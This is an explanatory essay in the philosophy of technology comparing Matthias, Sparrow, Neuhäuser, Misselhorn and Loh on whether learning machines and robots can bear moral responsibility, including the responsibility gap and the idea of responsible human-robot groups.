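# Christian Neuhäuser on robot responsibility, compared with Janina Loh, Catrin Misselhorn, Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow

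## What gap in responsibility did Matthias and Sparrow find?

Robot responsibility is a topic in the ethics of technology. It concerns who, if anyone, is morally responsible when a machine that operates without direct human control does harm. The debate took its present shape in the 2000s, when philosophers began to ask whether learning machines upset the ordinary rules for finding the person at fault. Five of them hold positions that bear closely on one another:

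- Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly answer.
- Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar result for autonomous weapons and inferred that armies should not use them.
- Christian Neuhäuser, in essays of 2014 and 2015, denied that robots are responsible agents but allowed that they can belong to responsible groups.
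- Catrin Misselhorn, in a book of 2018 and later essays, held that machines can be moral agents without being responsible.
- Janina Loh, in an essay of 2017 with Wulf Loh and a book of 2019, reworked Neuhäuser's idea of a responsibility network, a set of parties who hold different responsibilities for one large matter such as road traffic.

A person who is morally responsible for an act is answerable for it, and so deserves blame or praise. Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible only if they control the act and know what they are doing. Matthias requires that the person know the particular facts of the situation, decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

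A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused their deaths but does not deserve blame for them, though she would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Responsibility can also mean the duties of a role, such as a teacher's duty to keep a classroom safe, and neglecting such a duty can be grounds for blame.

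A moral agent is a being that can act morally or immorally. A moral patient is a being or thing that counts morally in how others treat it. A newborn child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Philosophers dispute whether every moral agent is also responsible, and Misselhorn's position depends on the claim that some are not.

Suppose a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road kills a pedestrian. The maker tested the car carefully and meant no harm, no engineer foresaw the manoeuvre, and nobody could have stopped it. The car caused the death, but is anyone to blame?

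### Matthias: the programmer loses control

Matthias starts from a principle that few would dispute, that responsibility follows control. Under the ordinary rule for machines, which applies this principle, the operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The operating manual separates the two cases, because it describes what the machine will do and so lets the operator predict and direct it. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns down the house while using one properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

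Sometimes nobody can be held responsible. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and there is nobody else to blame, so society covers the loss through means such as taxes and insurance.

In a second version of the story, the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores an image of the ground and an estimate of how difficult it was to cross, so it can later avoid ground that looks similar to a difficult stretch. This vehicle also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered only after landing.

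The other examples involve everyday settings. A lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns to gallop because it uses less battery power, and runs into a small child.

How much control the programmer loses depends on the technique. A conventional programmer writes every statement, can inspect all of it, and is rightly to blame for the errors. Matthias then describes a gradual loss:

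- With expert systems, which draw conclusions from written rules, the programmer no longer controls the order in which the program runs, but can still read the rules and correct them.
- With neural networks, what the system has learned sits in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly. The designer can only feed the trained network test cases and see what comes out.
- With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, learning continues during use. Any test goes out of date, and the designer has to permit errors because the system improves by making them.
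- With genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program itself. The designer of a neural network at least chose its architecture; here even that small amount of control is gone.
- With autonomous agents, such as space vehicles or programs that roam the internet, the designer is no longer on the scene and may hear of a fault only when it is too late to step in.

By the end, the programmer has turned from a coder into what Matthias calls a "creator of software organisms", and much of the lost control has passed to the environment in which the machine learns. Good statistics do not restore that control, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against the error that did the damage.

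Matthias also doubts that a human supervisor would help much. The machine often has more information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow, and a program meant to detect lung cancer in places without a pathologist cannot rely on one to check its results. He adds that simpler machines could not replace learning machines in tasks such as traffic control, medical diagnosis and planetary exploration. Society must therefore either stop using learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which it can justly blame nobody.

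The most doubtful step in the argument is from lost control to lost responsibility. An engineer who cannot control what a machine does in detail may still control whether it goes on sale. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate issue. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes it central, using the counterexample of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, yet most of us would hold the driver responsible, because the driver knew of the risk and set out anyway. By the same reasoning, someone who chooses to use a self-driving car knows that such cars may hit people. The chapter grants that a gap can remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

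Whether there is a gap therefore depends largely on what exactly someone has to foresee. Nobody foresaw that this car would kill this pedestrian in this way, although everybody knows that a self-driving car might kill some pedestrian. Matthias's argument requires foresight of the specific event, while his critics require only knowledge of the general danger. The epilepsy case favours the critics, but perhaps only because that driver took an unreasonable risk. We do not usually blame a careful and healthy driver when a child runs out from between parked cars, although every driver knows that children do this. If the maker of the learning car took a reasonable risk with proper care, knowledge of the general danger seems too little to make anyone blameworthy, and something like Matthias's gap remains. It is less clear how this gap differs from the case of the sandstorm on Mars, where nobody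 was to blame either and Matthias saw no special problem. His answer seems to be that such cases used to be rare accidents, whereas learning machines produce them routinely.

### Matthias's legal remedy

Matthias then looked for a remedy in the law. The subtitle of his dissertation, *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* (2008), "Automata as Bearers of Rights", calls it a plea for a change in the law. In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), he explained the idea using the example of a self-driving car. No programmer can foresee every traffic situation, he said, and an accident that nobody could have foreseen resembles an earthquake. The state can accept this, or it can look for someone to answer for the damage. If no human can fairly do so, perhaps the machine is the only remaining candidate.

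He thought this fairly easy in civil law, which concerns compensation, not guilt. The law already treats companies as liable, and by a similar fiction it could treat the car as liable and require it to carry insurance, with premiums paid from the value the machine produces. The machine would have to operate unsupervised and make its own decisions, but a chess computer already does that within the limits of the game. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, had by then proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility of machines. He also suggested that the information ethicist Bernd Stahl's concept of "quasi-responsibility" might help handle the gap.

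Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that by 2012 he had come to think criminal guilt and moral responsibility require so much of a machine that we are unlikely to see one that qualifies soon. Someone who reads only his book could easily miss this. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, a working paper from the Bavarian research institute bidt, presents the book as a case for the responsibility of certain forms of AI, though the paper itself rejects the idea of an "electronic person" in law. The insurance scheme would compensate the pedestrian's family, but there would still be nobody who deserves blame, so the moral gap would remain.

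### Sparrow: nobody to put on trial

Sparrow asked a narrower question about whom we should charge when an artificial intelligence does something for which a human would face a war-crimes charge. In his example, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. There is no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system has full information and bombs the soldiers for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have taken too many resources or because the bombing would frighten other enemy troops.

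Blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent. If they told the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take over the responsibility. Besides, an autonomous system is one that can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we do not hold responsible for what their children do after the children leave their care.

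Sparrow would not hold the commanding officer responsible once a weapon really chooses its own targets, although the officer looks like a better candidate. The officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but do not determine it, so the officer would be punished for a decision outside the officer's control. He thinks this differs from long-range artillery fire, where the officer who gives the order accepts that shells may land off target and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow is content to treat the weapons of his own day like artillery, including cruise missiles that pick out a target on arrival.

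The last candidate is the machine itself. For Sparrow, being responsible for a wrong means being a proper object of blame and therefore of punishment, and punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it might satisfy a wish for revenge, but it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that made a moral claim on us. Sparrow's test is demanding. If we discovered that we had punished an innocent robot, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it recompense. A robot that passed this test would be a moral person. Armies would then lose their motive for building it, since its destruction would be as bad as the death of a human soldier.

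Sparrow's premise about suffering is the most disputable part of his argument. He introduces it as an assumption about the most plausible theories of punishment, and someone who thinks blame can be appropriate without any prospect of suffering will not accept it. But his conclusion about present machines does not depend on it. Neuhäuser, for example, denies on other grounds that robots are responsible.

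Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers to explain how all three candidates for responsibility can be ruled out at once. Children make real decisions in battle, so the adults who give them orders do not fully control them. But the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will likewise be too independent for us to attribute their actions to anyone else, but not developed enough to bear the responsibility themselves.

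Sparrow argues that this gap is intolerable in war. The rules of *jus in bello*, which govern conduct during war, presuppose that someone answers for each death. Sparrow calls this a minimal form of respect for the enemy. To kill people without anyone accepting responsibility is to treat them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He admits that accidents happen in war for which nobody is to blame, but he argues that it is wrong to use a weapon whose nature makes this the typical result. One could insist that the officer take the blame anyway, but that would be unfair to the officer.

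Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, think Sparrow overlooked a solution. A person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. This weakens the complaint about unfairness, since a volunteer can hardly object, but it probably does no more than that. A general who agrees to take the blame gains no control over the bombing, and if blame has to be deserved, consent looks like a poor substitute for control.

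### One gap or two?

German readers often meet the argument in Misselhorn's version. In *Roboterethik*, Misselhorn (2019) writes that a gap opens when nobody intentionally programmed the machine to break the rules, nobody could foresee that it would, and nobody had control over it once it was operating. These three conditions are her summary, not Sparrow's wording. She adds that the argument can also apply to autonomous driving. The learning car meets all three conditions.

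Where they hold, there is no guilty party to find. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, separates this gap from cases in which so many people share responsibility that little seems left for each. One such case was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One person had left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults, so the problem was how to divide the blame. If Matthias is right, no one is to blame in the case of the car, and any proposal to share out responsibility, including Loh's, has to deal with that.

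Misselhorn's list fits Matthias at least as well as it fits Sparrow. For Matthias, the chain of responsibility breaks because nobody can predict or control the machine. Sparrow says in his discussion of child soldiers that the main problem is that the child, or the weapon, makes the choice, not that it is unpredictable. A child assassin may be a more reliable way to kill someone than a bomb. Strictly applied, this view could put the learning car outside Sparrow's gap, though it clearly falls within Matthias's. If the car has no ends of its own and is only hard to predict, it resembles the artillery shell, and whoever sent it onto the road is responsible for what it does.

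Matthias and Sparrow also draw different conclusions. Matthias describes a general problem, for lifts and toys as much as for spacecraft, and asks society to adapt its morals and its laws. Sparrow argues for prohibiting war robots, relying on the extra premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone bears responsibility for it. It is far from obvious that a similar premise applies to road traffic, since we already tolerate fatal accidents in which no one was at fault. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that he also opposes war robots, but mainly for political reasons. He objects that the military writes their rules in secret, without democratic control, and that a robot would not refuse an immoral order, whereas some soldiers have done so.

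Misselhorn credits Sparrow with the term "responsibility gap", but Matthias used it in the title of a paper published three years before Sparrow's article. Sparrow's article neither uses the term nor cites Matthias. Champagne and Tonkens correctly attribute the argument about weapons to Sparrow and the term to Matthias.

Replies to the responsibility gap have mostly taken three forms. The first treats a learning machine as still a tool, so its makers and users are responsible for whatever it does, although they may then be blamed for things they could not control. The second is machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can take moral considerations into account. Misselhorn works in this field, but she does not think such a machine would be responsible for what it does. The third is a hybrid approach that locates responsibility in people and machines together, with the risk that each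 party passes the blame to the next. Neuhäuser takes this approach, although he starts from the claim that a robot on its own is not responsible for anything.

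## Why does Neuhäuser deny that robots are responsible, and what is the alternative?

Neuhäuser set out his view in *Some Sceptical Remarks Regarding Robot Responsibility and a Way Forward*, a chapter in Misselhorn's collection *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015). He discusses the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve punishment or reward. He argues that robots do not meet the conditions for being persons, so we have no reason at present to regard them as responsible. He also thinks that other philosophers' proposals for weaker kinds of moral agency, meant to suit robots better, fail. But he allows that a group that includes robots can be responsible.

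### Dennett's conditions of personhood

Neuhäuser takes his standard from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who listed six conditions in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976):

- A person is rational.
- We can describe a person as having beliefs, desires and other mental states.
- Others take a certain attitude towards a person, and this attitude helps to make it a person.
- A person can return that attitude.
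- A person can communicate in language.
- A person is self-conscious.

Dennett's conditions of being rational and having mental states are easy to meet. He calls a thing an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. A chess computer qualifies, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win. Machines can also easily meet the condition concerning the attitude of others towards them. Neuhäuser opens his chapter with a scene from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a commander who has learned that one of his officers was a machine insists that to him she was "a vital, living person".

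The other conditions are harder to meet, because each requires thoughts about thoughts. To take the same attitude towards others, a being has to see them as having beliefs and desires. To tell someone something, a speaker has to intend the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. Dennett explained self-consciousness partly through the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people can want to have different desires, as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. Dennett did not think meeting all six conditions would settle whether a being is a person, because "person" is an ideal that humans only approximate and any threshold would be arbitrary.

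Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), report that Neuhäuser doubts, among other things, whether robots meet the condition of having an evaluative system with which to consider actions from a moral point of view. The idea probably comes from Gary Watson's essay *Free Agency* (1975), which Neuhäuser cites. Watson distinguishes what moves people to act from what they judge to be worth doing. A robot vacuum cleaner has something like a motive to clean, but it cannot judge whether cleaning is worth doing.

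Neuhäuser also sets a demanding standard for language use. He says in a note that a signal needs more than content to count, because animal signals also have content in a sense. A speaker must also be able to handle the different ways in which words present the same thing. For example, "Lewis Carroll" and "Charles L. Dodgson" name the same man, but someone can know both names without knowing that they refer to one person. He mentions two chatbots when discussing what machines could do at the time. He thought it was easy to tell that Cleverbot was not human, at least for someone who already knew. The other, Eugene Goostman, had by some accounts passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation.

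### What language models change

Neuhäuser limited his conclusion to the robots of his day, and his evidence is now out of date. Today's language models can explain the puzzle about Carroll and Dodgson, and they do not reveal that they are machines in the way Cleverbot did. Agents built on these models pursue goals over many steps, so they are at least as clearly intentional systems as any chess computer is.

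*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) builds on Dennett and reduces the conditions for personhood to agency, theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others) and self-awareness. It finds that the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models meet them. We may describe a system as having beliefs and goals whenever doing so is useful, but whether language models really have mental states is contentious, and human-sounding words can mislead us.

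Machines have advanced most on Dennett's language condition. They plainly failed it in 2015. They now meet it if it requires only competent use of words, though perhaps not if it requires the intentions that Dennett thought a speaker must have. Whether they can return the attitude of others is now an open question, since a model can describe what a user believes and adjust its answer accordingly. Self-consciousness and Neuhäuser's requirement of an evaluative system remain obstacles. A model can criticise its own answers and state values, but a system trained on human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it held any values. Neuhäuser may therefore still be right that robots are not responsible, but the clumsiness of chatbots is no longer evidence for his conclusion.

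Hakli and Mäkelä anticipated this kind of problem. If a philosopher argues that robots lack some capacity, an engineer can promise to build it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that engineers have built every relevant capacity into a robot, including consciousness and emotions, and argue that the robot would still not be responsible because of how it acquired them. They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one, until their dean secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. The two women now have the same relevant values and would defend them equally well, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. A robot resembles Beth in that others installed its values. Even a robot that learns must start with some goal, such as maximising a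 reward, and it cannot get rid of that goal.

*Designing responsible agents*, a reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Another obvious objection to Hakli and Mäkelä is that children, like robots, do not choose their first desires. They answer that the kind of influence matters, and that humans can later reject what others instilled in them. They imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, is sickened by the work and ends up a peace activist. But then the son differs from the robot in being able to revise his values, which is again a capacity that an engineer might promise to supply. The argument from history therefore seems to depend more on the argument from missing capacities than Hakli and Mäkelä suggest.

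### Weaker kinds of moral agency

Even if robots are not persons, they might be moral agents in some lesser sense. Neuhäuser considers three accounts of this kind.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), treat moral agency as a matter of degree. Loh (2016), in the overview *Roboterethik*, explains that they measure it by autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A hammer scores zero on both. A gun with a childproof lock has no autonomy, but its designers have built a moral value into it. An autopilot has much more autonomy but only a little moral sensitivity. In Wallach and Allen's terms, a device has operational morality when its designers and users wholly fix its moral behaviour. Only humans have full moral agency, but a machine with functional morality can itself assess and respond to moral considerations, though without human understanding or consciousness.

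In a 2006 paper on machine ethics, James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences, such as the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral categories and reasons with them. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an ordinary adult does.

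Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), dropped mental states altogether. For them an agent is a system with three properties:

- It is interactive, so it and its surroundings act on each other.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an outside prompt.
- It is adaptable, so its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

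Whether a system has these properties depends on how closely we look at it. A program that appears to adapt may turn out to look like it only follows fixed instructions once we can read its code. An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil, and it is good if its actions stay within a threshold that people have set. Floridi and Sanders call such an agent accountable but not responsible, meaning that we may repair, disconnect or delete it but would not blame it.

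Neuhäuser objects that all these accounts underestimate the practical character of morality and the problem of reasonable moral disagreement, which is disagreement among people who reason carefully and in good faith. He probably calls morality practical because deciding what to do in a particular case requires judgement, which no list of rules can replace. He cites Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality rests on principles, and a history of casuistry, the method of reasoning from one case to the next.

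Neuhäuser's point about disagreement is clearer. In a note against Misselhorn, he says that moral agents must be able to deal with such disagreement by deliberating about the moral value of their reasons. Otherwise they act only for reasons that "happen to be in line with morality". One of Loh's examples illustrates this, although she uses it for another purpose. A self-driving ambulance is taking a badly injured girl to hospital when another girl steps into the road. Braking will kill the patient and driving on will kill the pedestrian. Careful people will disagree about what the ambulance should do. If its software contains a rule for this case, the programmers have taken a side, and the ambulance has not considered whether the rule is good. Floridi and Sanders's threshold has the same problem, because someone has to decide where it lies.

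Human drivers hardly deliberate in an emergency either. Neuhäuser can reply that they are able to, and that they can afterwards question the reason they acted on. So he must be requiring the capacity to deliberate, not deliberation every time. His objection is strong against a machine that follows a fixed rule. It is weaker against a language model that can set out both sides of the dispute about the ambulance, although setting out reasons may still fall short of acting on one's own assessment of them. It is also unclear how much he disagrees with Floridi and Sanders, since none of the three thinks that present machines deserve blame. They still disagree about what it takes to be a moral agent, and Misselhorn disagrees with Neuhäuser on this too.

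### Agents that cannot suffer

Neuhäuser cites neither Matthias nor Sparrow in the chapter, but his view differs from Sparrow's. Sparrow thinks a robot must be able to suffer before anyone can hold it responsible, while Neuhäuser might count a robot as responsible if it reasoned well enough, even if it felt nothing. Floridi and Sanders assume some connection between being a moral agent and being a moral patient. Neuhäuser replies that the two might depend on quite different properties, such as rationality for agents and sentience for patients, so something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

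This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a responsible agent deserves punishment or reward, because it is unclear how we could punish something that cannot suffer. Neuhäuser's best answer is probably that people blame, fine and sometimes dissolve companies, although companies feel no pain. Sparrow would say that only the people in the company suffer from the fine. If he is right, companies are not responsible agents either, and Neuhäuser would lose the model for his alternative.

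### Robots in responsible groups

In an earlier book, *Unternehmen als moralische Akteure* ("Companies as Moral Agents", 2011), Neuhäuser had argued that companies can be morally responsible. A company makes decisions by set procedures, keeps records of its reasons and can change its policy when someone shows that it was wrong. Its human members can also argue about what is right, which Neuhäuser thinks robots cannot do. Presumably, a group can be responsible for work in which robots take part because its human members supply the moral judgement, and the group as a whole answers for the result.

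If companies can be responsible, one might ask why robots cannot. List, in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, uses this comparison to defend, tentatively, the view that AI systems might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents, like corporate entities. Neuhäuser can answer that a company gets its moral understanding from people, while a robot on its own has nobody to get it from. That answer works only as long as robots lack moral understanding of their own.

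The chapter also cites Iris Marion Young and David Miller, political theorists who wrote about large harms to which many people contribute. Young contrasted the search for a guilty party with her "social connection model". In her view, people who buy clothes made in sweatshops have usually done nothing blameworthy, but they share a responsibility to change the injustice because they take part in the process that produces it. This responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends partly on how much power they have and how much they benefit.

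To decide who should put a bad situation right, Miller considers who caused it, who is morally to blame, who is able to help and who has special ties to the victims. Any one of these connections can be enough to give someone the task, and when several people are connected, we have to weigh their connections against one another. In a later essay, also on Neuhäuser's list, he asks whether those who have done their share must do more when others fail to do theirs.

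Both theories help to decide who should act after the learning car's accident. The maker caused the death through its product, profits from the car and is best able to change it. The owner, the city and the licensing authority also take part in the system that put it on the road. All of them can have duties to compensate the family and prevent another death, even if none did anything wrong. But these duties do not imply that anyone deserves blame, so Matthias's gap can remain. His insurance scheme would also have compensated the family, though by making the car itself liable. Neuhäuser's approach seems an improvement because it puts the duty on parties who can understand it.

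What it means to integrate a robot into a group is harder to say. If the robot is a member with a role, it presumably has duties. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the duties of an institutional role frequently depend on moral ones, so robots that are not moral agents face a barrier to holding such a role. If the robot is only equipment, a company with robots is in the same position as a company with lorries, and the proposal adds little to the ordinary responsibility of owners.

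Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, takes a middle position. He grants self-driving cars a fairly sophisticated kind of agency but denies that they act independently. In his view, they collaborate with people who start, supervise and manage what they do, and he thinks this leaves much less room for responsibility gaps. His account fits a car whose makers watch how it drives and can change its software, but it fits less well when the car makes a manoeuvre that nobody foresaw or could stop.

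### Can a mixed group be responsible?

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) criticize Neuhäuser's proposal in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*. They read him as claiming that humans and machines can form a hybrid agent, a group that acts as a single unit and meets the conditions of moral agency. The machines, as fairly autonomous parts of this agent, then carry some of the responsibility for what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only a moral agent is fit to bear even part of the responsibility. They argue that robots cannot be moral agents, because others engineered their values, and so cannot be partly responsible.

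The reply is convincing if Neuhäuser held that view, but his own abstract does not show that he did. There he proposes to integrate robots into responsible groups "without conceptualizing them as moral agents themselves". He holds the group responsible and does not give the robots a share. Similarly, a hospital can be responsible for a wrong diagnosis to which an X-ray machine contributed without the machine sharing the blame. Giving robots a share would also be hard to reconcile with his denial that they are responsible agents.

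A companion paper, *Bad Arguments for Responsibility Sharing* (2018), rejects three arguments that humans and machines share responsibility. The first is that if properties such as autonomy come in degrees, a robot with a little autonomy may have a little responsibility. However, there may well be a minimum below which it has none. The second starts from the responsibility gap and assigns to the machine any responsibility that humans cannot fairly bear, but a machine isn't suited to bear responsibility just because no human is. The third is that a person and a tool can form one larger agent, an idea called extended agency. Even if they do, the tool need not have every property of the whole. None of these arguments appears in Neuhäuser's abstract.

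Hakli and Mäkelä also argue that a hybrid group cannot be responsible at all, and this does threaten his proposal. They already doubted that purely human groups could be responsible. In the 2016 paper they argue that responsibility ends up with a group's members, because the members give the group its purpose and control the actions through which it acts. This conflicts with Neuhäuser's view of companies, even when no robots are involved. Learning machines make the problem worse because, as Hakli and Mäkelä point out, no collection of people has the necessary knowledge and control either. Adding the machine to the group does not obviously supply what is missing, since the machine controls its movements but does not understand their moral importance.

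The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* defends a position closer to Neuhäuser's. If the aircraft maker Boeing had AI agents among its members, its human members could still give it an understanding of moral matters. But a group is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. Mixed groups may often fail to meet this condition, and then they aren't culpable, however bad their actions are.

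The company's responsibility then depends largely on which action we ask about. Nobody at the company could apply moral understanding to the swerve when it happened. But people there decided to release a car that would keep learning, and the company can answer for that decision. If the decision was reasonable, the company is no more to blame for the death than its members are.

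## Can a machine be a moral agent without being responsible?

Misselhorn and Neuhäuser agree that present machines are not morally responsible for what they do. Misselhorn thinks a machine could still be a moral agent, because acting morally requires less than being responsible for one's acts. Neuhäuser rejects any such lesser kind of moral agency.

Neuhäuser reports that Misselhorn, in *Robots as Moral Agents* (2013), counted a being as a moral agent if it can act for moral reasons. Small children and animals that act out of sympathy would qualify, and robots could too. In a volume that Misselhorn edited, Neuhäuser objected to that paper that moral agents must deliberate about contested reasons. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn 2022) discusses moral disagreement without naming Neuhäuser, so readers have to infer a reply from her theory.

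Suppose a two-year-old gives her teddy bear to a crying friend. It seems natural to say that she did something good, and did it because her friend was sad, although we would not have blamed her for keeping the bear. This supports Misselhorn's idea that a being can act well before it can be responsible for its acts. The example gives less support to the same claim about robots, because the child acts from sympathy, and Misselhorn says that machines so far feel neither compassion nor guilt. If a robot resembles the child, it must be in having the same kind of reason for acting, without the feeling.

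### Agency in degrees

Misselhorn developed her theory in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018) and later essays. She holds that agency comes in degrees and varies along two dimensions, autonomy and intelligence. Autonomy here means operating without outside intervention, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, rather than setting one's own ends. A machine that can learn has more autonomy than one that cannot. Animals, humans, groups and some machines all have some degree of agency.

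Misselhorn uses a chess program to answer the objection that programmers make the decisions and the machine merely carries them out. The program picks out the relevant information, works out which moves the rules permit and chooses the most promising one. It plays far better than its programmers, so they can hardly have chosen its moves. AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer example, because it started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself.

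The chess program's software still determines every move, even if nobody can predict the moves. Misselhorn accepts this and replies that the same would be true of humans if the laws of nature fixed everything they do. Her reply seems fair, but unpredictability alone cannot make something an agent, since nobody can predict a roulette wheel either. The chess program differs from the wheel because its moves serve a goal. Hakli and Mäkelä would add that the goal came from the programmers.

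Misselhorn calls such machines agents partly because their makers cannot predict or control what they do, which also makes it hard to hold the makers responsible. As machines become more capable agents, their makers become less responsible for what they do, but the machines do not become responsible in their place. This is probably why she calls agency without responsibility "the central mark of AI systems".

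### Moral reasons without consciousness

A chess program is an agent but not a moral one. To be a moral agent, a machine must act for moral reasons. Misselhorn takes her account of reasons from a theory that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason combines a belief with a pro-attitude, which is an attitude, such as a desire, that something ought to come about. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. A moral reason includes a moral pro-attitude. Someone may give to charity, for instance, because she judges it good to increase happiness and believes her gift will do so.

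Misselhorn considers whether a machine can have beliefs and pro-attitudes. She thinks Dennett's test of useful prediction makes moral agency too easy, because it ignores what goes on inside the machine, and that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of thought as computation in an inner language makes it too hard. She also takes seriously John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a manual, without understanding a word. If Searle is right, machines have no real beliefs. But they may still have what Misselhorn calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which do the same job in a machine as beliefs and desires do in us. These states involve no consciousness, and they have meaning only because people program and use the machine. Misselhorn calls a machine a moral agent in a functional sense if it has such states and uses them to process moral information.

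Misselhorn gives the example of a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. She counts this as a basic form of functional moral agency. But if humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, she argues, it would stop being a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

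This fits poorly with her criticism of Dennett. If the chatbot is a moral agent because of its inner states, it is odd that it stops being one when its last reader dies, since those states have not changed. If it is a moral agent because people interpret it as one, she is closer to Dennett than she suggests. She could reply that the states go on working but are no longer about anything. Either way, she claims much less for machines than most people would expect from the phrase "moral agent".

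Responsibility requires more than moral agency. Misselhorn lists four conditions for it: the person acted of her own free will, the act would not have happened without her, she intended it or at least accepted its consequences, and she knew the consequences or could have found them out with reasonable effort. The learning car that kills the pedestrian meets the causal condition, but it has no free will, and it is doubtful whether it intends or knows anything.

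Applying the condition about accepting consequences to the car's maker raises the dispute over Matthias's argument again. The question now is whether accepting a general risk counts as accepting this particular death.

Misselhorn still separates agency from responsibility, and now does so for art as well. *Alles nur Fake?* (2026), the Hamburg institute IfKI's announcement of her September 2026 lecture, presents the thesis that AI can be an aesthetic agent but cannot bear aesthetic responsibility. On this view, AI therefore cannot be the author of an artwork, alone or with people. If the same holds in ethics, a machine that works in a team bears none of the team's responsibility, a conclusion Neuhäuser could accept.

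### Does the care system answer Neuhäuser?

Misselhorn's theory offers one answer to the charge that machines merely act in line with morality. Kant describes a merchant who does what duty requires by treating customers honestly, but only because it is good for business. Misselhorn places moral machines somewhere between this merchant and a person who acts out of duty. A moral machine does better than the merchant because it has to recognise what is morally relevant in a situation and respond for that reason.

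But Neuhäuser means a different kind of luck. A machine with a bad moral rule would detect the features the rule mentions and apply it just as reliably as a good one. If the rule is good, the credit belongs to whoever chose it.

The best test is a machine that Misselhorn recommends, a care system for elderly people who live at home. It has to decide how insistently to remind someone to take her medicine, and how long to wait before calling her family if she has not moved. Privacy, health, self-determination and the worries of relatives conflict in these decisions, and reasonable people weigh them differently. Misselhorn therefore proposes that the system learn each user's values through training and daily contact, and then weigh these concerns as that user would. It would suit only people who can make basic decisions about their lives but cannot manage physically on their own, and nobody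 should have to accept care from a robot.

Misselhorn's care system is the part of her work that deals most directly with the problem Neuhäuser raised, though she does not present it as a reply to him and he does not discuss it. Mrs Weber might want as little monitoring as possible, even if help would then come late after a fall, while her neighbour might want the opposite. The system can serve both without having to decide who is right.

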